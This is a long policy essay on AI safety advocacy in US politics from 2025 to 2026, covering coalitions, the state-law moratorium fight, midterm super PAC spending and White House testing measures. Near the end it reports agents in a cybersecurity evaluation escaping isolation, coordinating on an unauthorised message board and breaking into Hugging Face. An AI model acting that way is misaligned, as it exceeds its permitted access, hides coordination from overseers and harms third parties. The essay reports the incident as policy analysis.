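The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (October 2026) argues that executives and officials use the Chinese threat to justify an unpopular build-up of AI. It cites Kevin O'Leary, the television investor, who wants to build a nine-gigawatt data centre in Utah and has told opponents that if they want China to lead, they should just stop building data centres. The article sees surveillance and lost jobs at home as a greater danger to American democracy than China. It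 also warns that hostile talk about China has led to violence against Asian Americans and could bring back the political persecution of the 1950s.

FLI and MIRI rarely make that last point. They oppose the race because they expect the resulting AI to destroy the winner, and that objection would hold even if every official who cited China were sincere. Still, both sides distrust companies that help write their own rules, want developers to be liable for harm, and think the government has used China as an excuse not to regulate. The two sides also overlap. Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, as did Public Citizen, a consumer group.

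There is disagreement about whether superintelligence is coming at all. In November 2026, Common Dreams quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She said the danger comes from the people who control AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger.

The disagreement affects policy. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep using today's AI to monitor workers or screen welfare claims, so a critic of corporate power would gain little from it. A company could also bargain with its unions, pay for its own electricity and protect its users' data while training a system that nobody can control. An international body that tracks every large cluster of chips would also worry people who already think too few institutions control AI. In its statement, the AFL-CIO refuses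 to accept that AI adoption is inevitable, while FLI says it wants powerful AI tools quickly, as long as people can control them.

### The charge of lost influence

Critics in the White House and Silicon Valley say FLI's efforts would slow innovation and cede ground to China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. People who share FLI's fears object that a group that rejects the government's goal may lose the chance to improve what the government does anyway, such as testing models for bioweapons risk.

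These groups sometimes used the government's language. Van Beek's submission is the clearest case, and MIRI did something similar in *Response to RFI*, its comments on the Action Plan. MIRI said that AI poses existential risks, but it also covered "maintaining US technological leadership" alongside coordination with China. It stressed that its recommendations would strengthen American AI governance whatever one thought about extinction. The security-minded groups similarly offered officials reasons that did not depend on believing in catastrophe.

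FLI later sought influence with voters and members of Congress rather than the White House. If the White House would not consider a limit on superintelligence, access to the administration was of little use to people who wanted that limit above everything, and their money was better spent elsewhere. After the midterm elections, Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, declared that "the pro-human movement is winning". In *Statement* (2026), he argued that voters in both conservative and liberal states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. He named no candidates and gave no figures, and people had many other reasons to vote as they did, so his statement is weak evidence of influence.

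It is also unclear what such voters would be asking for. FLI's ads were about work and children, and its declaration listed superintelligence among 32 other principles. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida agencies to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. A legislator who wanted to please the same public could pass strict rules for chatbots and do nothing about the race.

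Leo McKee-Reid, who runs the AI safety company Neolithic, supports a temporary global pause. He told Common Dreams that China is also worried about existential risk, and that giving up on international policy too early is "a loser attitude".

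## Groups that looked for new allies in both parties

Many Republicans who wanted America to win the AI race distrusted the companies running it. In 2025 and 2026 several AI safety groups built campaigns around that distrust. Their main arguments were about children, jobs, family life and states' right to pass their own laws, though they sometimes mentioned American leadership or superintelligence. The approach took shape in the summer of 2025, when these groups and some unlikely partners defeated a ban on state AI laws.

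### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* noted that this would cover AI used in hiring, housing and government benefits. The clause would also have suspended laws already in force, and Congress offered no federal rules to replace them. The Markup (2025), a technology news site, counted 20 such laws in California and 30 more proposals before its legislature.

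Republicans planned to pass the package with a simple majority, under a procedure that excludes provisions unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States would have had to pause their AI laws to remain eligible for additional broadband funding, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

The largest technology companies supported the moratorium, as did David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies while China moved ahead.

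The opponents, who had little else in common, included the Teamsters union, the NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals and 40 state attorneys general. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised more than 140 civil society groups, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, made a practical complaint to Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Texas had just passed a law protecting children from some uses of AI, and its legislature would not meet again for two years.

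Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but could not accept a clause that stopped states from protecting their citizens. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the news agency AP that everyone in the movement agreed on beating China but disagreed about how. A Republican could therefore accept the dominance framing and still vote against the moratorium, so the safety groups did not have to win an argument about China first.

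Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, nearly saved the clause. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on creators' control of their likeness. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis in which it argued that the text might not protect those laws. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders the next day. Meanwhile the podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office to object.

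Blackburn withdrew, saying the language did not do enough for "kids, creators and conservatives", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the whole clause. The Senate agreed 99 to 1 early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

The near-unanimous vote exaggerates the opposition. Neil Chilson, a critic of strict AI rules, said Senate leaders knew they had lost and arranged the margin to save face. The outcome depended on a few Republicans, including Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, whose votes the party needed because no Democrat would support the package.

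Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives the AI safety groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, along with LawAI, much of the credit for changing Blackburn's mind, but it describes the result as more a victory for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium that exempted protections for children and creators but still blocked state laws on catastrophic risk. Transformer guessed that a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks would have passed. Nobody can test that guess, but the deal she accepted is good evidence for it.

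### The December order and the Alliance for a Better Future

The fight brought together conservatives who had hardly worked on AI policy before. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank on economic policy, recalls in *Fighting for a Better Future* that the field had been "virtually non-existent" on the right. Many of the few conservatives in the field joined a Signal group chat to oppose the moratorium, and the chat continued after the vote. In September 2025 they met to write shared principles, chiefly "no preemption without protection," meaning that Congress could override state laws only if it passed strong protections of its own. In the meantime they would promote state laws, such as age limits for AI companion apps.

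Littlejohn's account bears on the dispute over why Coefficient Giving had found so few conservative projects to recommend, and supports Luke Muehlhauser's claim that few people on the right worked on AI policy. But a couple of dozen turned up within months once they had a cause they cared about, which suggests that the shortage was not permanent, although their cause was the family rather than catastrophic risk.

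In November 2025 the industry's lobbyists and the administration tried to attach the moratorium to a defence spending bill. UnHerd (2025) listed Hawley, Paul and Bannon among the opponents, along with the Republican governors Sanders and Ron DeSantis and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom.

In December, Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order that told officials to list objectionable state AI laws for the Attorney General to challenge. States with such laws could also lose broadband funding, according to AP. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump had to rely on lawsuits and the same money Cruz had tried to use in June. He also directed Sacks and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflicted with his policy.

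DeSantis and Hawley criticised the move. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI tools for children, told the conservative news site The Daily Signal that the split was between what he called free-market extremists and people who wanted to protect blue-collar jobs or families (*Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*).

Estes and Littlejohn had already begun turning the Signal group into an organisation. It launched on 23 March 2026 as the Alliance for a Better Future, just after the White House released a light-touch framework for federal AI legislation. Estes became its chairman, and Littlejohn chaired a policy council with representatives of nine organisations, including Heritage and the Institute for Family Studies. The alliance's chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" while eliminating state protections. The launch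 video showed parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children.

The new alliance still wanted America to win the AI race. In the Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), Estes argued that America needed trustworthy AI to win and could not beat China "by copying China's values". In its programme, the group also asks for AI that foreign adversaries cannot exploit and protection for workers whose companies ask them to train their own replacements. A think tank that argues from security and leadership could accept some of this, but it would probably not begin its case with the family.

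The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. That is a large sum for conservative AI advocacy, some of which Good Ventures had declined to fund. Neither the Axios article nor Littlejohn's account names the donors, though Littlejohn thanks American Compass for supporting his own work on the project. US law lets most nonprofits keep their donors' names out of public filings.

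### The Alliance for Secure AI

The Alliance for Secure AI appeared in June 2025, during the moratorium fight, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* introduced it as a new AI safety group. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, is a Republican strategist who worked with the early Tea Party movement. He was working on catastrophic AI risk before the moratorium fight. In March 2024 he co-founded Americans for AI Safety, which his partner Mark Beall called, to their knowledge, the first AI safety super PAC. Beall had led AI policy at the Defense Department, and VentureBeat quoted him calling on X for urgent safeguards before "an AI 9/11".

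Within weeks of its launch, the alliance was running separate advertising campaigns for the left and the right. Peyton Hornberger, its head of communications, told Woolf that people sceptical of AI had "two big buckets" of concerns: immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen mental health crises, and existential threats. State legislators were mostly working on immediate harms. Her example was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after what his parents describe as encouragement from ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI and testified to Congress.

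Steinhauser had a different argument for evangelical Christians. He explained that they believe God made people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing should supersede people. This argument is closer to the fear of losing control of AI than one about chatbots is, though it rests on theology rather than on a forecast about the technology. Bannon's colleague Joe Allen went further and called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors".

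Some of the religious allies would not have accepted a position against the AI race. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down.

Woolf does not report who funds the Alliance for Secure AI, so it is hard to tell how far the group's two advertising campaigns reflect what its funders want.

### Money for the 2026 elections

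The industry responded to the moratorium's defeat with campaign money. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertising but must disclose its donors. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Brockman each gave $25 million.

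Public First, run by former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, promoted the opposite policy. Carson is a Democrat who also led Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Stewart is a Republican from Utah. The network has a Democratic super PAC, a Republican one, and a third for both parties. All three receive money from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

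Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that at least $5.5 million of that money came from undisclosed donors. Public First Action, a nonprofit, had passed at least that much to its super PACs. Its only disclosed donor was the AI company Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it influenced federal elections, so the super PACs' money must have come from other donors, whom the nonprofit would not name. Six people had given to the super PACs directly and so appeared in public filings. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000. Cohen thought that using a nonprofit to keep some donors private "seems pretty standard". That is true, but it fits poorly with the group's first listed priority for AI companies, which is accountability and transparency.

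Public First Action also planned a $15 million campaign to support Republicans who had backed AI guardrails. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported that the first advertisements, costing more than $7 million, would feature Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. Hawley was not up for election in 2026, so the spending on him rewarded his position rather than helping him win a race.

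A third network, the Guardrails Alliance, began in June 2026 with money from technology workers and labour unions. Its founders, the progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, set out to oppose both the technology industry and the Trump administration. The alliance wanted many of the same rules as Public First but was not interested in winning over Republicans. According to Blavity, it had raised about $5 million by its launch and hoped to raise another $15 million.

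| Network | Known donors | Spending on the 2026 elections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Ron Conway | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and researchers; others unnamed | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
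| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers and labour unions | More than $1 million against two candidates, among other spending | Both candidates lost |

The figures for the first two networks come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report on NDTV Profit. The writer Molly White, who tracks super PAC spending on House and Senate races, counted $79 million for all AI groups. Public First's own total may include advertising by its nonprofit that her count leaves out.

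### The primaries

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat, in which Alex Bores, a state legislator, finished second. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

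Bores's defeat showed other legislators that writing an AI law might hurt them in an election. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an opponent of regulation. The industry's network also lost support from some of its donors. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the spending against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

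Public First did better in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. She won her March primary against a more progressive challenger.

### The November results

Leading the Future won a larger share of its races mainly because it chose easier ones. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its riskiest bet was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting her, but Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

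White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and counted AI and cryptocurrency money together. The side these industries backed had lost nine of the twelve such races called by the morning after the election. Crypto groups spent far more than AI groups, so this result is weak evidence about AI money alone.

Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in a national swing that would have defeated many Republicans whatever the AI groups spent, so Carson's description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" is too strong. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler found in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks had largely withdrawn from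 direct support for candidates in most general elections. They quoted the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes, who said of her party's message on AI that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

Voters in the election were uneasy about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds said it would do society more harm than good, and local voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people can vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, and the results don't show how many were worried about catastrophic risk.

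The strategy worked less well with Republicans. Most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network had supported them. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that Public First had more success with Democrats. Its new allies in Congress may therefore be mostly Democrats, whose party was already more willing to regulate. They still need Republican votes, as Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the election, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could also veto whatever passed.

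Byron Donalds is an exception. Both networks promoted him, and Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting his campaign for governor of Florida. He won and endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. It isn't clear whether Public First's advertisements influenced him, since he had backed guardrails before they ran.

### Whether the approach hides the main fear

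People worried about catastrophic risk had mixed feelings about these victories. In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, welcomed the Senate vote but complained that hardly anyone had publicly raised catastrophic risk. The politicians who mattered had talked about privacy, copyright, children and bias against conservatives, though the writer presumed that larger fears had some influence in the background.

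The writer defended using other people's objections to stop a bad law, since any true reason is enough for a senator to vote no. But to pass a good law, its supporters have to say what it is for. A reader drew the opposite lesson from the moratorium fight, that a campaigner should gather a huge coalition and use whatever argument works. Blackburn's compromise supports the writer's view, because she had negotiated to protect the things her allies talked about, which did not include laws on catastrophic risk.

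The Dossier, a partisan newsletter on the right, made a harsher accusation. It called Humans First, a campaign for AI rules, a front for wealthy donors who used conservative voices to promote a progressive agenda. It based this on the founders' jobs at the Center for AI Safety, which it said had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. It claimed vindication when Humans First appointed the Republican activist Amy Kremer as chair and moved its progressive staff into a separate organisation. A grant to the founders' employer doesn't show that donors wrote the campaign's message, but such accusations are easy to believe when groups address the left and the right separately and keep their donors' names private.

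Hornberger answered that the Alliance for Secure AI discusses both kinds of danger, and that legislators turn to immediate harms first because they are already happening. Steinhauser and Beall had spoken publicly about catastrophic risk since 2024, so the alliance's leaders have hardly hidden their views. The charge also fits the Alliance for a Better Future poorly. That group grew out of earlier fights over children's online safety, and Littlejohn openly states his larger fears, including that Americans will cede power "to forces beyond democratic control".

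Some allies reject the idea that AI poses an existential risk. The investor Roger McNamee, a critic of the technology companies, told Woolf that AI firms talk about existential risk to make their products seem revolutionary. He would support tough rules for chatbots but would be a poor ally for a law about superintelligence.

The charge is strongest against campaign advertising. Bores had co-written a law about the most advanced models, but an advertisement he shared during the primary told the story of Adam Raine, a teenager who died. That story may well win more votes than one about safety plans at AI laboratories. But a candidate who wins that way has a mandate to regulate chatbots, and must still persuade colleagues to regulate more dangerous AI.

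By November some candidates were willing to mention the fear of human extinction themselves. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won re-election in Georgia, told his supporters on election night that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI risks human extinction. He was attacking billionaires as much as warning about AI.

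## What each approach won in Washington and what it did not

By the midterm elections of November 2026, Donald Trump had been back in office for 21 months, long enough to compare what safety groups asked of his administration with what it did. The groups that argued from security and American leadership made the most detailed requests, in March 2025, so their record is the easiest to check.

| Request | What the government did | What was missing |
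|---|---|---|
| Research on how models work and how to control and test them | Recommended it in the AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Money and deadlines |
| A federal body that tests advanced models | Kept CAISI, with up to $10 million for 2026 | A permanent head and published results |
| An end to H20 chip sales to China | Stopped them in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and allowed the stronger H200 in December | The control itself |
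| Government tests of new models | Order of 2 June 2026, with up to 30 days' early access | Any duty to take part, and any subject besides cybersecurity |
| Outside audits of AI companies | White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Legal force, and a stated way of checking compliance |
| Incident reports, and attention to loss of control | Super Intelligence Force, October 2026, which is to study both | A decision |

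The administration responded to most of these requests, usually with something weaker than the groups wanted. It refused their requests on chips, where an argument about beating China should have been most persuasive.

### Research and the testing centre

The closest matches between request and result are in the AI Action Plan. The Institute for Progress (IFP) had proposed a large interpretability programme that defence agencies could coordinate, and four months later the White House recommended one under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. IFP seems likely to have had some influence, because it had argued that the military can't rely on systems nobody understands, and the White House gave the same reason. The match could still be a coincidence, since the White House received more than 10,000 comments and the armed forces could want predictable machines without a think tank's advice.

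Congress, rather than the White House, then provided the money. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes instructions accompanying the 2026 budget that call for at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at the standards agency NIST, and up to $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. The administration had wanted to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, but the Senate Appropriations Committee said the bill rejected that cut.

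NIST also changed the purpose of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. Citing the Action Plan, it dropped "Safety" from the name and said the consortium would focus on innovation and adoption. The National reported that six task groups would still work on measurement and evaluation, and that some of the earlier work would continue. This was typical of what the plan's research items achieved, in that people who measure AI systems kept a place to do that work, under an agency that no longer described its purpose as safety.

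CAISI did better in Congress than in the executive branch. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law, which would stop a president from closing it by order. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) says the bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would allow $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that figure insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. A year earlier, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo had recommended between $67 million and $155 million. The bill would also rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which fits IFP's proposal to give the old institute a national security mission.

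In the executive branch, the centre was struggling by the autumn. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the centre got a new director in April but lost them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. It stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

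Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff recently had to start reporting informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior officials there. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry, and Caroline Siegel Singh of FAS said she hoped nonpartisan experts would do the job. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had told the government to call AI "super intelligence".

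The end of publication probably matters more to funders than the name does. Coefficient Giving funds work that helps outsiders see what new AI systems can do, and a government laboratory that keeps its results private doesn't help with that.

### Chips for China

In March 2025 IFP and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked the White House to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, which in practice stopped the sales for about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed a deal under which the government would take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

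In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is several times as fast as the H20 at the calculations used in training, and its memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, more than twice the limit of two that IFP had proposed. Trump also issued his order against state AI laws that month.

Advocates could win the dispute over chip sales by showing that the sales would help China catch up, without persuading officials about catastrophic risk. But people who wanted the sales also appealed to American leadership, saying that Chinese companies which depend on Nvidia would have less reason to build their own chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, favoured looser controls. Because both sides accepted American leadership as the goal, the outcome depended on which side the president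 believed about how to achieve it, and he also had a share of the sales revenue to consider.

### The June 2026 order

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The administration had no rule for intervening in this way.

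On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). White House officials were meanwhile arguing over a more formal arrangement. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. The officials settled on a voluntary scheme in which developers could give security agencies up to 90 days of access to a model before its release. Trump invited company executives to watch him sign it on 21 May.

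Trump called off the AI executive order about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already on their way. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to him in the hours before. Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks feared the scheme would become a licensing regime in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

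This was a setback for the security and leadership framing. The draft dealt with hackers and federal networks, both very conventional security subjects. It ruled out mandatory licensing, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. But Trump dropped it for the sake of American leadership, and a source told the news site Axios that it was "just something doomers wanted" (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)).

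Twelve days later he signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to set the level of cyber ability at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates the repairs.

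The lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identified two notable changes from the May draft. The window shrank from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and the agencies must now also consult the Commerce Secretary. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico, which called the shorter window "the AI industry's latest victory".

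The order's definition of a covered model depends on cyber ability alone. A model that was poor at hacking would fall outside it even if it could help someone design a pathogen or was unusually good at deceiving its developers. IAPS had asked for tests of deception, scheming and automated AI research, but the order includes none of these. It also doesn't mention CAISI, which had been testing models since the Biden years. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, the centre had to take down its announcement of the May agreements while the White House worked on the order.

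Between the cancellation and the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that voluntary cooperation was as far as this administration's policy would go. They accepted that a long review makes participating companies ship later than those that don't take part, and that officials who help choose trusted partners can favour some firms. But they thought having no order was worse, because the government would keep getting access through private arrangements with no stable rules.

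The framework that followed was confidential. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology led a letter asking Trump to publish it. The search for allies had reached both left and right. The 28 signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity, the Koch network's free-market group, on the right. They argued that secrecy favours the largest laboratories and damages public trust. Even on a question of open government, this broad coalition also appealed to competition with China, arguing that open debate would help the government "maintain its lead over China in the AI race".

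### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on the safety of advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy had asked for compulsory outside audits. The companies accepted a voluntary version, which Trump called "morally binding". Six weeks later his administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

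Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump wanted it to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies.

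RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists three areas of risk that the Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to examine at its first meeting: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third is new. In July 2025 the White House left evasion of human control out of the risks it listed for frontier testing, and the June 2026 order did not address it either.

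The Force may also recommend a law requiring laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round the safeguards in their systems. Its charter proposes examining the idea, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton has spoken in favour of it, saying of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

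There are reasons for doubt. Sacks leads the science council that will write the risk study, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He helped stop a much milder measure in May. The Force must also report on the consequences of excessive regulation. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who is drafting a federal AI framework with Obernolte, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

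### Who can claim the credit

Mythos Preview explains the timing of the June order better than any campaign does. Safety groups had been asking for government tests since early 2025, in language chosen to suit the administration. Officials left testing to voluntary deals with CAISI for more than a year, then began drafting an order within weeks of seeing what the model could do. Platformer also attributed the change to Mythos.

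The autumn measures followed a worse incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The testing organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. ABC News linked the accord to alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Clayton defended compulsory reports by citing another case, in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

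The contents of the June order are further evidence against giving advocates much credit. A cyber defence official would want nearly everything in it even if no AI safety movement existed, and it includes none of the requests that only the movement makes. Control of models reached the agenda in October, after agents had publicly escaped control.

Advocates can still claim some credit, mostly for work they had done beforehand. CAISI still existed in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, partly because a varied group of organisations had defended it in February 2025. The voluntary review also resembles the "kick the tires" period that Frazier had proposed with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. After leaving the White House in 2025, Ball joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that Jaan Tallinn's fund supports, but there is no evidence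 that the fund's money paid for this idea.

Pressure from the right may have helped revive the order after Trump dropped it. In the week of the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter, organised by the campaign Humans First, urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release, a much stronger measure than the draft order. The White House was also divided, and a faction around Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed. It is not publicly known whether the outside pressure or Bessent's faction had more influence in those twelve days.

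In 2024 FAS wanted Congress to require developers to report dangerous abilities. In March 2025, when a legal requirement looked hopeless, it proposed a voluntary scheme instead. Nineteen months later, Trump's task force was considering a legal duty to report incidents. That duty would cover things that have gone wrong rather than abilities found in testing, but it is closer to FAS's 2024 request than to the voluntary scheme. FAS lost little by softening its request, since the administration accepted neither version at the time, but it doesn't seem to have gained much either.

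### Attacks on funders and grantees

In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that public distrust of AI came from a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of wealthy donors who he said had spent $1 billion on it. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good. She named Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was by far the largest funder on her list.

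*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a reply from an Open Philanthropy spokesperson. The spokesperson said that technology had drastically improved human lives and that AI could speed up science and economic growth, but that AI also posed "some unprecedented risks — a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The spokesperson described the funder's grants as support for thoughtful, nonpartisan work.

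The sum Sacks mentioned is believable. Manifund's Trace database later listed $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, although much of this pays for laboratory research rather than persuasion. His claim about its effect is much weaker. He pointed out that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. Those figures match an Ipsos survey, but the American share in its 2022 edition was 35%, so Americans had become slightly more positive about AI while the donors were spending more. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the fears the billionaires talk about.

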